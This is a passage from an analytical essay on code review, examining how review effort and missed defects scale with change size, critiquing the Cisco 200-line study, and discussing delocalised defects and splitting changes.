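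### Waiting and reading

The median pull request in the GitHub data has 22 changed lines, which a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would finish in under seven minutes. The median time to merge is 18 hours, about 160 times as long, so nobody is looking at the change for most of the time to merge.

Suppose a reviewer reads a 20-line change in 6 minutes and a 200-line change in an hour, and either may wait between two hours and three days before the review starts. Effort grows tenfold (b = 1), but the latencies overlap almost completely, so size and latency are only weakly correlated. The GitHub result is therefore equally compatible with reviewers who read every line at the same speed and reviewers who skim everything over 200 lines.

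Latency can also rise with size for reasons other than reading. A reviewer may put off a 1,000-line change until they have a free afternoon, and a large change may go through more rounds of revision while its author is busy with other work. The exponent of 0.27 for time to merge is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the exponent for effort.

The tool also affects how long a review lasts. Kudrjavets and colleagues studied waiting times in four projects on Phabricator, where someone has to merge an accepted change by hand, and found that the median share of a review's lifetime that came after acceptance was between 29 and 63 percent. The share was about 1 percent on Gerrit, which merges accepted changes automatically by default. Measuring only up to acceptance excludes this delay, but not the wait before the reviewer starts. The first response came after a median of four or five hours, and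 no tool in the study recorded when the reviewer started reading.

Kudrjavets and colleagues also sorted the reviews by size into ten equal groups and counted how often the first response was an acceptance. The share fell as changes grew, as one would expect if larger changes give reviewers more to object to, but rose again from about 180 lines. Based on their experience in industry, they suggest that engineers review bigger changes lightly past some threshold, and they ask others to test this.

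Large software firms log how long people spend looking at code changes. For each change, which it calls a diff, Meta (2022) tracks "Time In Review", the time the diff spends waiting for reviewers, and "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at it. Meta set out to reduce Time In Review and monitored Eyeball Time as a safeguard, since it would fall if reviewers began approving diffs without reading them. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a Meta trial with a similar safeguard, which tested a tool that steered diffs towards less busy reviewers. The trial covered 28,000 authors, and the time needed to perform a review did not change. Comparing Eyeball Time with lines changed would show how review time grows with size at one company, but Meta's account of the metric gives no breakdown by size.

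*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviews at Google take thousands of developer-years every year, and that the most expensive part of the process is the time code authors and reviewers spend "shepherding" a change from first draft to merge. This total includes the code authors' own work on the change, so dividing it by the number of changes would overstate the reviewers' effort per change.

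Researchers can measure reading time directly on a small scale. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers timed each participant from opening a pull request to completing the review, recorded the screen and subtracted breaks. Fitting an exponent for effort requires this kind of timing over a wide range of sizes. The Lucent, GitHub and TATA 1mg studies report correlations or standardised coefficients, so the exponents given above for Lucent and GitHub are reconstructions from percentiles.

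Diffs have recently grown enough that the change should show up in such logs. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lines in each diff landed by a person rose by 105.9 percent in a year, while the number of diffs per developer rose by 51 percent, which together make roughly three times as much code per developer. Reviewers would have needed about three times the hours to give each line the attention it got a year earlier. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, which shows that the queue is growing but not whether Eyeball Time per line has fallen.

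### The claim of exponential growth

The Chromium browser project's guide for contributors seems to contradict all of this. It asks them to keep patches to a reasonable size and warns that "Review time often increases exponentially with patch size." It offers no data. In the mathematical sense, exponential growth means that each additional block of lines multiplies the time by the same factor. If 100 lines took half an hour and every further 100 lines doubled that, a 1,000-line patch would take 256 hours. The warning probably means only that time grows faster than size, so that b is above 1.

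Even this weaker claim is far from the reconstructed exponents of 0.2 to 0.4. The guide may still describe a real effect, because authors who follow such advice split difficult changes, and the large ones that remain are often easy. In the merge-time study, Kudrjavets and colleagues classified a random sample of 100 unusually large pull requests from their data. Only 38 were new code or bug fixes. The other 62 were moves and renames, code copied to older versions, dependency updates, documentation, merges between branches and deletions of dead code. These are quick to check, so data with many of them will show a low exponent, even if 1,000 lines of new logic would take ten or twenty times as long to review as 100.

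Engineers' own limits also suggest that they don't expect to read large changes at the recommended speed. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) surveyed 75 engineers for *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, and the median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines, which would take four hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Google's guidance is that 100 lines is reasonable and 1,000 is too large.

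The evidence suggests that reviewers spend fewer minutes per line on large changes. The Lucent hours are the most direct evidence. The later studies are consistent with them but mostly measure waiting time. These data don't establish how much review time the large changes needed. A Lucent reviewer who spent only a little more time on a 60-page design than on a 20-page one may have found much of it routine, or may have run out of time and missed defects in the last 30 pages.

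## Defects missed in larger reviews

Reviewers who spend less time on each line of a large change probably miss more of its defects. Programmers know this mostly from the rule of thumb that a review should cover no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The rule comes from a 2006 study at Cisco, and guides to code review still repeat it.

### The Cisco study

SmartBear, which sells code review tools, ran the study with the Cisco team behind MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change before it entered version control. They held no review meetings and used SmartBear's Code Collaborator, which logged the lines of code, person-hours and defects in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, summarised the results in CM Crossroads, and a free SmartBear book gives the full account.

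SmartBear did not fully trust the logged defects, so it counted defects itself by reading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Conley writes in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that it counted any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. Renaming a variable for clarity counts as a defect by this definition. Changes like this, which make code easier to maintain, may well have been the majority, since Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, cite a finding that 75 percent of the defects reviewers detect make code harder to maintain without making it malfunction.

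The 300 reviews averaged 32 defects per thousand lines. Reviewers found nothing in 61 percent of them, and in the others the defect density ranged from 10 to 130. Cohen found that density dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. He called 200 lines a good limit and 400 "the absolute maximum". Kudrjavets and Rastogi, however, have worked on projects where engineers insisted on splitting any review over 20 to 30 lines, and on others where reviews of thousands of lines were standard.

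The total of 3.2 million lines overstates the study's size. It averages 1,280 lines per review, more than three times Cohen's maximum, and 64,000 lines per developer over ten months. A few enormous reviews may account for most of the lines, or the total may include imported and generated code. Conley says SmartBear cut down the data before analysing it, so many of those lines may not have affected the 200-line limit.

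The limit is based on at most 300 reviews. In *A bogus study on code review*, wesleyac (2017) extracted the points from the graph in SmartBear's book and found only 213. Of these, 147 had a defect density of zero, and 138 of those were changes of 100 lines or fewer. A version of the graph that circulates online has only two points above 400 lines, and its vertical scale is wrong by a factor of four. Two reviews are too few to support the statement on SmartBear's website that density is "almost zero after 400".

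wesleyac argues that so many zeros among the small changes contradict the study's main claim, because a density of zero would mean that the reviewers had failed to find anything. But small changes often contain no defects. At 32 defects per thousand lines, a 20-line change has 0.64 on average, so if defects fall at random, over half of such changes have none. wesleyac also thinks that the study's claims are mostly true and that its data simply don't prove them, which is a fair verdict.

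Some sources state the finding more strongly than Cohen did. Atlassian, which also sells development tools, tells readers in *code review best practices* that reviewers find most defects in the first 200 lines. Cohen compared small reviews with large ones, and his summary doesn't cover where in a large review the defects turned up. Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* cites a 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests by Mariotto and colleagues, in which pull requests of 200 to 400 lines contained 66 to 75 percent of the defects that reviewers detected. That share depends on how many pull requests fall in the range, and doesn't show how many defects reviewers missed. If every pull request in a project were 300 lines long, the share would be 100 percent regardless of how well people reviewed.

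### The 70 to 90 percent yield

SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* says that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70 to 90 percent of the defects. SmartBear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* gives the same figure directly after the Cisco result, as if the study had measured it.

A yield is the share of defects that reviewers find, so to measure it SmartBear would have had to learn how many they missed, for instance by following the code through testing and use, as Fagan did at Aetna. Neither Cohen's article nor Conley's account describes such a measurement. Both describe only counts of defects found, and the white paper defines density as the number of defects found, "not how many there are".

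The figure is also high compared with rates researchers have measured. Paulk's programmers caught a little over half of the defects in their own code when they read at 200 lines an hour or slower, and SmartBear's advice allows reviewers to read 400 lines in an hour.

SmartBear also claims that lightweight reviews find as many bugs as formal inspections in a fifth of the time. Conley points out that nobody ran formal inspections on the MeetingPlace code, so SmartBear could only compare its results with averages from other companies' projects.

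### Larger changes in other projects

Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, also linked larger changes to worse reviews, using a different measure. They asked developers which comments had helped them, trained a program to recognise useful comments, and applied it to 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. The share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. This measure avoids some of the problems of density because it divides by the number of comments, not lines. But a 40-file change may attract more useful comments in total than a 2-file change, and counting comments doesn't show what reviewers overlooked.

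Kelly, Sherif and Hops (1992) found a similar pattern in JPL's inspections of documents as well as code. Teams that covered more pages in one meeting found fewer defects per page. JPL followed Fagan's two-hour limit on meetings, so teams with more pages usually had to go through them faster. This makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of speed.

*Investigating Code Review Quality*, by Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence of this group because it looks at the bugs that reviewers missed. It covers 28,127 reviews from 2013 of changes to Mozilla's code, including the Firefox browser. For each later commit that fixed a bug, the researchers found the commit that had last changed the lines the fix removed, and counted it as the source of the bug unless it came after the bug report. By this method, reviewers had missed a bug in 54 percent of the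 reviews. Larger patches and patches that touched more files were more likely to contain a missed bug, both in the project as a whole and in each of the three modules examined separately.

The 54 percent is probably too high. Mozilla's tracker uses "bug" for feature requests as well as faults, and Kononenko and colleagues counted every entry as a fault. When they checked the output for 100 commits by hand, they found that 9 percent of the supposed bug sources changed only formatting, comments or blank lines.

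The finding on size is also weaker evidence of a decline in review quality than it appears, because a larger patch has more places for bugs. Suppose a 34-line patch, roughly the median, has a 54 percent chance of containing a missed bug, and every line carries the same independent risk. A 68-line patch then has no missed bugs only if neither half has one, so its chance of containing a missed bug is 1 − 0.46², or 79 percent. The chance rises by 25 points with no decline in review quality. The size coefficient in the regression, 0.102 per unit of log size, implies a rise of only about 7 points when size doubles if the logarithms are natural, or 11 if the number of files doubles too.

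In the Mozilla study by Kononenko and colleagues, the chance of a missed bug rose with patch size, but more slowly than it would have if each line carried a constant risk. The result therefore can't show that large patches got worse reviews per line. It doesn't prove that they got better ones either, because mixing risky and safe patches flattens the curve. The study also excluded the largest 5 percent of commits, those over 650 lines, and its model explains only about 13 percent of the variation.

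Kudrjavets and Rastogi quote two more studies that reached the same conclusion. Dos Santos and Nunes (2017) found that patch size "negatively affects all outcomes of code review" that they used as indicators of effectiveness, and Baum and colleagues (2019) found that reviews of smaller changes were more effective.

### Attention and the order of files

One explanation for worse reviews of larger changes is that reviewers run out of attention before they reach the end of the file list. GitHub and Gerrit list the changed files alphabetically by path, and reviewers tend to start at the top.

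Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of file order in *First Come First Served*, an experiment with 106 participants. They planted two unrelated defects in two files of a change and swapped the files' positions between two groups. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, reviewers were 64 percent more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last, and spent significantly less time on later files.

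Fregnan and colleagues found that the odds of detecting one of two defects were 64 percent lower when its file came last, while position made no difference for the other. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half the reviewers find the defect when its file comes first, about 26 percent find it when the file comes last. The experiment did not compare small changes with large ones, so it shows that reviewers can pay less attention to files later in a list, but not how much detection falls as the list grows.

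Rahman and colleagues looked for the effect in 330,343 pull requests with at least two files, drawn from 182 open-source projects. Each time a file appeared in a pull request (756,814 cases), they recorded its position, the number of files in the pull request, the comments it received, and whether it later needed a bug fix. The share of files that later needed a fix rose from 56.7 percent at position 1 to 61.5 percent at position 30. The correlation between position and later bugs was 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05 percent of the variation.

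Rahman and colleagues used a crude measure of bugs. They labelled a file buggy if the next pull request to change it included a commit to that file with a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail" in its message. A commit called "fix typo" would count. The bug might also be years old, or lie in a part of the file that the earlier pull request never touched. Two people checked 384 commits by hand and almost always agreed with the labels. This supports using the keywords to find bug-fixing commits, but doesn't show that the previous reviewer could have caught the bug. The data include only files that someone changed again, and 57.5 percent of them received the label, which is probably far more than had real escaped defects. This much noise would make a real effect of position look smaller than it is.

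Some of the rise may come from pull request size instead. Thirtieth files come only from pull requests with at least 30 files, while first files come from pull requests of every size. Alphabetical order matters too, because paths that begin with "docs" come before those that begin with "src", and source code probably needs more bug fixes than documentation. Rahman and colleagues found consistent trends when they analyzed program files alone, but that analysis doesn't separate production code from tests.

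Rahman and colleagues also found that later bugs were least common in pull requests with about ten files. The rate was over 60 percent for pull requests of two or three files, 35.1 percent at ten, and over 59 percent for more than twenty. They suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to review. If that were right, the rate should fall and then rise gradually across the middle sizes.

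The dip to a rate of 35.1 percent at around ten files covers only a narrow range of sizes. The chi-square statistic for size, 6,822, measures how far the rates for all sizes stray from the overall 57.5 percent. It is small enough that at most about 33,000 of the 756,814 files can belong to sizes with a rate as low as 35.1 percent. The dip therefore looks more like a quirk of the data than the best size for a review. The labelling rule may also explain the high rate for very small pull requests. If a developer needs three attempts to fix a fault and opens three small pull requests in a row, the rule would mark the file as buggy in the first two.

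The result on comments is more useful because it does not depend on the bug label. Each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7 percent lower odds that a given file received any comment. If half the files in a two-file pull request get a comment, then by this estimate reviewers would comment on about three files out of ten, three out of twenty, and two out of thirty. If this estimate holds, reviewers eventually comment on fewer files in total as pull requests grow.

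Comments are only a rough sign of attention. Many large pull requests consist of moves and renames, which need few comments. Rahman and colleagues also found that the files they labelled buggy had 17 percent higher odds of a comment than the others, after allowing for size. Reviewers may have noticed these files were difficult and still missed a defect, or their comments may have been about style.

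### Size in the denominator

Defect density is the number of defects found divided by the size of the change, which can make reviewers seem to miss more in larger changes. This could happen even if code contained 20 defects per thousand lines, scattered at random, and reviewers found every defect in changes of any size.

| | 10 lines | 100 lines | 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of defects | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
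| Reviews that find none | 82% | 14% | 0% |
| Lowest possible density above zero | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Average density | 20 | 20 | 20 |

On a graph of this invented case, the 10-line changes would have densities of either zero or at least 100, while the 1,000-line changes would cluster around 20. The upper edge of the points would fall steeply as size rose, even though these reviewers miss nothing at any size. The Cisco graph has many zeros among the small changes, and Conley quotes SmartBear as finding that densities for changes under 200 lines are "often several times the average", as they would be here. Only the average for all reviews of a given size, including the zeros, would show whether density really fell.

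Most changes are small enough that a single defect greatly affects their defect density. Kudrjavets and colleagues list median sizes of 20 lines on GitHub, 24 at Google, 25 in Apache and 78 in Chrome. One defect in a 24-line change gives a density of 42 per thousand lines, above the Cisco average of 32.

Counting moved or unchanged lines in a change's size also creates a false decline in defects found per line, because those lines make the change look larger without adding any defects.

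The problem is worse when both quantities in a comparison have been divided by size. Laitenberger and colleagues raised this objection to Christenson's analysis of code inspections, which compared preparation effort per thousand lines with defects found per thousand lines. Suppose two teams each prepare for four hours and find eight defects, one in a 400-line module and the other in an 800-line module. Per thousand lines, the first team spent 10 hours and found 20 defects, while the second spent 5 hours and found 10. On a graph of these rates, doubling the effort would seem to double the defects found, even though both teams spent the same time and found the same number.

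Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring how the number of defects found grows with size, instead of dividing defects by size. The Lucent path analysis did this, and the number of defects found in code would have had to vary more than three times as widely as size to grow in proportion to it. A count that grows more slowly than size is not an artefact of division, but it could mean either that reviewers missed more in the larger artifacts or that the larger artifacts had fewer defects per line.

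### Fewer defects per line to begin with

Large artifacts may actually contain fewer defects per line. Basili and Perricone found in 1984 that larger modules had fewer errors per line than smaller ones, even though they were more complex. One possible reason is that every module has to exchange data with the rest of the program, and the mistakes people make there are spread over fewer lines in a small module. Large changes also tend to include more text that is hard to get wrong, such as moved code, test data and lists of constants.

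As with Fagan's modules Lima and Delta, nobody can tell from density alone whether a larger change had fewer defects or its reviewers missed more of them. Cohen interpreted low density both ways. In the graph of density against size, he took it to mean that reviewers had missed defects. But in the 15 percent of reviews where authors had written notes to guide the reviewers, density was 30 or less and reviewers most often found nothing, and he concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes.

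Cohen considered whether the authors' notes had lulled the reviewers. He checked 300 reviews with notes, found reviewers disputing the notes and looking at other parts of the code, and took this as clear evidence for the favourable explanation. Conley was sceptical because SmartBear did not report how often reviewers found defects in the lines that authors had annotated. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Cohen recommended using defect density to find risky code, again treating it as a measure of how many defects the code contains.

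Any of these readings can be right in a particular case. But if a lack of defects can explain low defect density in annotated reviews, it could also explain it in large reviews, and Cohen's summary doesn't rule that out. Ruling it out would require knowing how many defects testers and users later found in the large and small changes. Paulk had this information and found no significant effect of size once he allowed for review speed, but his classroom programs were too small to show whether the same is true for a change of several thousand lines.

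### Less time per line

If reviewers do miss more in larger changes, lack of time may be the whole reason. The arithmetic is simple:

defects per line = defects per hour / lines per hour

Cohen says to expect reviewers to find 15 defects an hour. If they read 300 lines an hour, they find 50 defects per thousand lines, whatever the size of the change. This density can fall as changes get larger only if reviewers read faster or find fewer defects per hour.

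According to Conley, SmartBear found no discernible relationship between reading speed and the size of the change, and reviewers found a constant number of defects per hour. Taken literally, these two findings contradict the third, that defect density falls above 200 lines. The evidence for a constant hourly rate is that 94 percent of reviews had fewer than 20 defects an hour regardless of size, but the rate could have varied a great deal below 20. Reading speeds may also have been too scattered for SmartBear to see a relationship with size, since Conley mentions reviewers who took widely different times over the same code. At least one of the three findings must be only roughly true, and the published summaries don't show which.

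The value of the 200-line rule depends on why reviewers find fewer defects per line in larger changes. If the reason is that they read large changes faster, a reviewer who spent five times as long on a 1,000-line change as on a 200-line one would find the same share of its defects, and splitting the change would only be more convenient. If they find fewer defects per hour even at the same reading speed, extra time in proportion to size would not be enough to find the same share.

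There is some independent evidence that lack of time lets defects through. *Systematic Improvement of Technical Reviews in Large-Scale Systems Development*, by Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, reports that deficient reviews were a cause of 66 percent of the defects in a root-cause analysis at Lucent, and that those defects took up 73 percent of the effort spent on fixing bugs. The deficiencies included missing or incomplete reviews and inadequate preparation. At Mozilla, Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers with longer queues of waiting reviews missed bugs more often, and that experienced reviewers missed them less often. Neither study shows that lack of time affected large changes more than small ones.

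Researchers could separate the effect of size from that of time per line by planting known defects in changes of different sizes and giving reviewers the same number of minutes per line. The changes could still contain different kinds of defects. For example, a mismatch between two files can't exist in a one-file change. If reviewers working at the same speed find a smaller share of the defects in a ten-file change, the reason may be that some of those defects are harder to see.

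## Defects that span several parts

A delocalised defect lies in the relation between pieces of code that each look correct on their own. To find one, a reviewer has to compare the pieces, and the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of pieces. This is the strongest reason to expect a size exponent above 1. If every defect sat on a single line, reviewers could check the lines one at a time, and review time would grow roughly in proportion to the amount of code.

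Suppose a developer switches a payment system's settings from seconds to milliseconds:

```
# settings.py (in the change)
- RETRY_DELAY = 30       # seconds
+ RETRY_DELAY = 30000    # milliseconds

# worker.py (not in the change)
time.sleep(RETRY_DELAY)
```

The edited line and its comment are both correct. But Python's `time.sleep` counts in seconds, so after a failed payment the worker now waits 8 hours and 20 minutes before trying again. A reviewer can't find the fault by reading `settings.py` alone, because it shows only next to a file that the change doesn't touch.

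In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood took the word "delocalised" from Soloway, who used it for code that serves one purpose but is scattered across a program.

### Counting the pairs

A part can be a function, a file or a paragraph. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n parts, so 10 parts have 45 pairs and 100 parts have 4,950. Ten times as many parts means 110 times as many pairs, so the exponent for comparing every pair is about 2. The time to read the parts is proportional to their number, so the exponent for the whole review lies between 1 and 2. The table is based on a reviewer taking ten minutes to read a part and one minute to compare two.

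| | 10 parts | 100 parts | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 1 |
| Reading and comparing every pair | 145 minutes | 5,950 minutes | 1.6 |
| Reading and comparing related pairs, four per part | 120 minutes | 1,200 minutes | 1 |

Reviewers need to compare only the parts of a program that depend on each other, not every pair. Programmers divide programs into modules so that each part uses only a few others. If a program has n parts and each is related to at most k others, there are at most n × k / 2 related pairs. For a fixed k, that limit grows in proportion to n, an exponent of 1. When k is 4, ten parts have at most 20 related pairs and 100 parts have at most 200.

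The result changes little if the limit of four is relaxed somewhat. If k doubled to 8 in the larger change, the review would take 1,400 minutes instead of 1,200, and the exponent would be 1.07. A settings file that all 99 other parts read exceeds the limit, but it adds at most 99 pairs.

The more important condition is that the reviewer knows which pairs are related. A code editor can list every place that uses `RETRY_DELAY`, but that search misses related code that doesn't contain the name. For example, a monitoring script might read the worker's log and raise an alarm for any wait longer than 60. The reviewer has to remember that the script exists or go back to comparing every pair.

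Most of the pairs a reviewer might need to check combine a changed part with an unchanged one. In a program of 1,000 parts, 9,945 pairs include at least one changed part if the change touches ten parts, and 94,950 do if it touches 100. A change ten times as large therefore has about 9.5 times as many pairs, an exponent of 0.98. So when pairs with unchanged code are included, even the worst-case effort grows almost linearly with the size of the change. The effort also grows with the size of the program, as much for small changes as for large ones.

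### Inspecting object-oriented code

Dunsmore and his co-authors came across delocalised defects while studying object-oriented code, the style used in languages such as Java. Such programs consist of classes, each with many small functions called methods, which often call methods in other classes. In one of their examples, a short method checks whether an email address is already registered. To review it, an inspector has to know what three other methods do, none of which is defined nearby.

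In the first experiment, 47 third-year computing students inspected Java code with 20 defects, some natural and some planted. Nine of the defects were delocalised, meaning that finding them required understanding something outside the class under inspection. Half of the students or fewer found each of the eight hardest defects. Six of those eight were delocalised, including the two that nobody found. The published discovery rates average 51 percent for the delocalised defects and 76 percent for the others. Haste is unlikely to explain the missed defects, because the students read only about 100 lines an hour, half the usual limit.

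The researchers arrived at the category of delocalised defects by asking what the hardest defects in their first experiment had in common, so they could not use the same experiment to test it. They tested it in a second experiment with 64 students, planting equal numbers of delocalised and local defects. The delocalised ones were again harder to find.

The second experiment also tested a remedy. Inspectors started with the classes that depended least on others and wrote a short specification of what each method did, which anyone reading a later class could consult instead of rereading the method. Inspectors who used this technique found about as many defects on average as those who read however they liked, and they took longer, although the technique should in principle make each relation easy to check. They did find some defects that nobody in the other group found. The specifications might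 save time in later inspections of the same code, but the experiment didn't run long enough to show this.

In a third experiment, a checklist did better than either the specifications or a method that followed a user's actions through the program. Dunsmore's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002), recommends that teams combine at least two ways of reading. Doing so increases the effort of each inspection, though not necessarily the exponent.

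### Working memory and change size

To compare two parts, a reviewer has to keep one in mind while reading the other, and people differ in how much they can keep in mind. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested whether this difference affects the defects reviewers find. Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small change and then two larger ones to jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. The changes contained 22 defects, most of them planted, and the researchers classed six as delocalised. Afterwards, 45 of the participants took a memory test in which they remembered letters while doing sums.

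Memory score had a correlation of 0.24 with the number of delocalised defects found and −0.01 with the number of other defects found. One would expect this if delocalised defects are hard because reviewers have to hold several things in mind, but the effect is modest, and some people with high scores found few delocalised defects.

Review time correlated more strongly with the number of delocalised defects found (0.44) than with the number of other defects found (0.28). In the regression model for delocalised defects, each additional defect found was associated with about 47 more minutes of review, although reviewers who found more may also have taken longer because they had more to write up.

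Larger changes led to lower detection rates. Baum and colleagues compared small and large changes using one kind of delocalised defect, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, a method for moving a column took the old position first and the new one second, but the call in another file reversed them. Both values are integers, so the compiler would not report an error. Participants found this defect 76 percent of the time, but found similar swaps in one of the large changes 32 to 40 percent of the time. For each swap in the large change, 10 to 12 of the 25 people in a group missed it but had found the one in the small change, and at most one person did the reverse.

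The averages for all 22 defects allow a broader comparison:

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Lines an hour | 220 | 1,230 | 520 |
| Delocalised defects found | 76% of 1 | 35% of 2 | 21% of 3 |
| Other defects found | 50% of 2 | 35% of 7 | 41% of 7 |

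Across the two large changes, reviewers found 27 percent of the delocalised defects and 38 percent of the others. Detection fell much more for delocalised defects than for the others between the small change and the large ones, which fits the pair-counting argument. But the small change had only one delocalised defect, and it may have been easy to find.

This experiment can't show whether large changes need more time per line, because participants chose their own pace and, as the table shows, read the large changes two to six times as fast as the small ones. Change A contained a lot of moved code, which explains some of the speed. Reviewers might have found as many swaps in the large change if they had read it at 220 lines an hour, which would have taken well over two hours instead of 24 minutes.

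Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger changes overloaded reviewers or just made them put in less effort. If overload were the cause, the increase in size should have hurt reviewers with low memory scores most, but the researchers found no significant sign of that. Tiredness could also have played a part, since the small change always came first. Its effect was probably small, because reviewers found the swaps about as often in the second large review as in the first.

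The researchers also tried showing related parts of a change next to each other. Reviewers may have found defects faster this way, but the results were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Reviewers do ask for files grouped by dependency, though, according to Rahman and Codabux in *Breaking the Alphabet*.

### Code outside the change

In the jEdit experiment, the researchers made sure that participants could see both halves of every delocalised defect without needing code from outside the change. In everyday reviews, one half may be in code that the change doesn't include.

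In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) measured how often review comments refer to code that the change leaves alone. The study covers 92,042 comments on pull requests that AI coding agents wrote in 2,034 GitHub repositories. A program picked out the names in each comment and looked them up in the repository as it stood before the change. In 6.5 percent of the comments, at least one name belonged to an existing item outside the change. For example, one agent had edited `swapParent.ts`, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was in a file the agent had not touched.

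A larger repository has more names that can match by accident, so Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size. They matched for only 1.1 to 1.4 percent of comments. In the main analysis, the odds that a comment named outside code were 1.35 times as high in a repository with ten times as many code files (95 percent interval 1.15 to 1.59). That would raise a share of 6.5 percent to about 8.6 percent. Comments on pull requests without signs of agent authorship showed a similar rise, so the pattern is not limited to code written by AI.

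These reviewers therefore had to know about more code than the change itself, and a count of changed lines leaves out that additional code. However, the odds of such comments rise slowly with the size of the repository, by a third where proportional growth would raise them roughly tenfold. Growth would be slow if each part is related to only a few others, however large the program becomes. It would also be slow if reviewers of very large programs knew only their own part of the code and so could not name anything outside it.

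This evidence has several limits:

- Farrag counted comments, not hours or defects. A reviewer who opens three other files and finds nothing wrong leaves no trace in the data.
- The program missed many references. In a validation sample of 600 comments, it found 59 percent of those on agent pull requests and 44 percent overall, while about a fifth of the comments it flagged were mistakes. The true share on agent pull requests is probably nearer 9 percent than 6.5.
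- An estimate that corrects for these errors, from a simpler model, puts the odds ratio at 1.22, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.69. That interval includes 1, so the rise with repository size could be absent.
- The rise comes mainly from small and mid-sized repositories. Below 1,500 code files the odds ratio was 1.67, and above that it was 0.97, though with a wide interval.
- The study compares different repositories with one another. It doesn't follow a single program as it grows.

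The evidence for the share itself is stronger than the evidence that it grows. Even at 6.5 percent, a reviewer who writes 30 comments will refer to outside code in about two of them on average.

### Splitting a change before review

The usual advice for large changes is to split them. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested this in a controlled experiment with 28 developers and students. The participants first learned a small Java game by adding three features to it. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files. The changes added a new behaviour for one of the game's enemies and restructured the code for all of them. Half of the participants got everything in one pull request, and the other half got two, one for each purpose. The researchers had planted three defects.

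| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The researchers chose not to correct for testing several outcomes, and a standard correction for the three kinds of comment would have made that difference non-significant. Splitting also made no measurable difference to how well participants understood the purpose of the change.

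In one false alarm, a reviewer of the combined pull request misjudged how parts of the code were related, objecting that only one class used a certain method when other classes used it too. Screen recordings showed that reviewers of the separate pull requests looked up more of the surrounding code, which may be why they raised fewer false alarms. The experiment suggests that splitting can reduce false alarms without adding review time, but not that it helps reviewers find more defects. However, the combined change was only 100 lines, small enough to review in one sitting, and splitting may help more with a change of 1,000 lines.

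Several tools try to separate tangled changes, which mix unrelated purposes, without the author's help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two of them and calls their evaluations preliminary. Tao and Kim (2015) built a tool that divides changes by heuristics, and students who used the divided versions did better on review tasks in a similar amount of time. Barnett and colleagues (2015) found that people understood changes better when an automatic technique had decomposed them. Neither evaluation shows that the tools reduce the number of defects that escape review.

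Shrinking a change by hand also has risks. One of the 24 software professionals Baum and Schneider interviewed described learning to skip files that seemed irrelevant, while knowing that a relevant change might be hidden in them. Baum and Schneider also warn that very small changes add overhead and duplicate work, since each reviewer has to understand the same surrounding code again.

### What splitting saves

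With the invented times in the first table, reviewing 100 parts as one change and comparing every pair takes 5,950 minutes, while reviewing them as ten changes of ten parts takes 1,450. Splitting saves 4,500 minutes because reviewers no longer compare the 4,500 pairs whose parts fall into different changes. Leaving out these comparisons makes review time grow linearly.

If the parts in different changes are unrelated, skipping the comparisons between them misses no defects. Suppose each part is related to four others, and the author splits the change along module boundaries so that 180 of the 200 related pairs stay together. Splitting then saves only 20 minutes out of 1,200, because a reviewer who knew which parts were related would not have compared the others anyway, and review time already grew linearly with size. In that case, the benefits of splitting are shorter sessions and perhaps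 fewer false alarms.

Review time may fall sharply after a large change is split because reviewers are less tired, because they no longer compare unrelated parts, or because they no longer compare related ones. The last is dangerous because each small change looks fine on its own. If an author changes a function's units in one pull request and updates its callers in the next, the first reviewer can't see whether every caller will be updated, and the second sees only the callers the author remembered.

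Moves, renames and clean-ups that don't change the program's behaviour are usually safe to separate from new features, and a compiler or automated tests can check many of the relations that cross the boundary. A new data format and the code that reads it are better kept together, even when the result is too long for one session. If a team has to split such a change, someone should check the connections between the pieces after the last one arrives. In the invented example, checking 20 connections takes 20 minutes. If the author had split the parts at random, about 180 of the 200 related pairs would cross a boundary, and the check would take three hours.

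Keeping changes small does not prevent delocalised defects either. The change to `RETRY_DELAY` is a single line, but a reviewer can find its defect only by opening `worker.py`. A team that judged its reviews by minutes per changed line would count the time spent reading that file as waste.

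## Specifications, manuscripts, proofs and legal files

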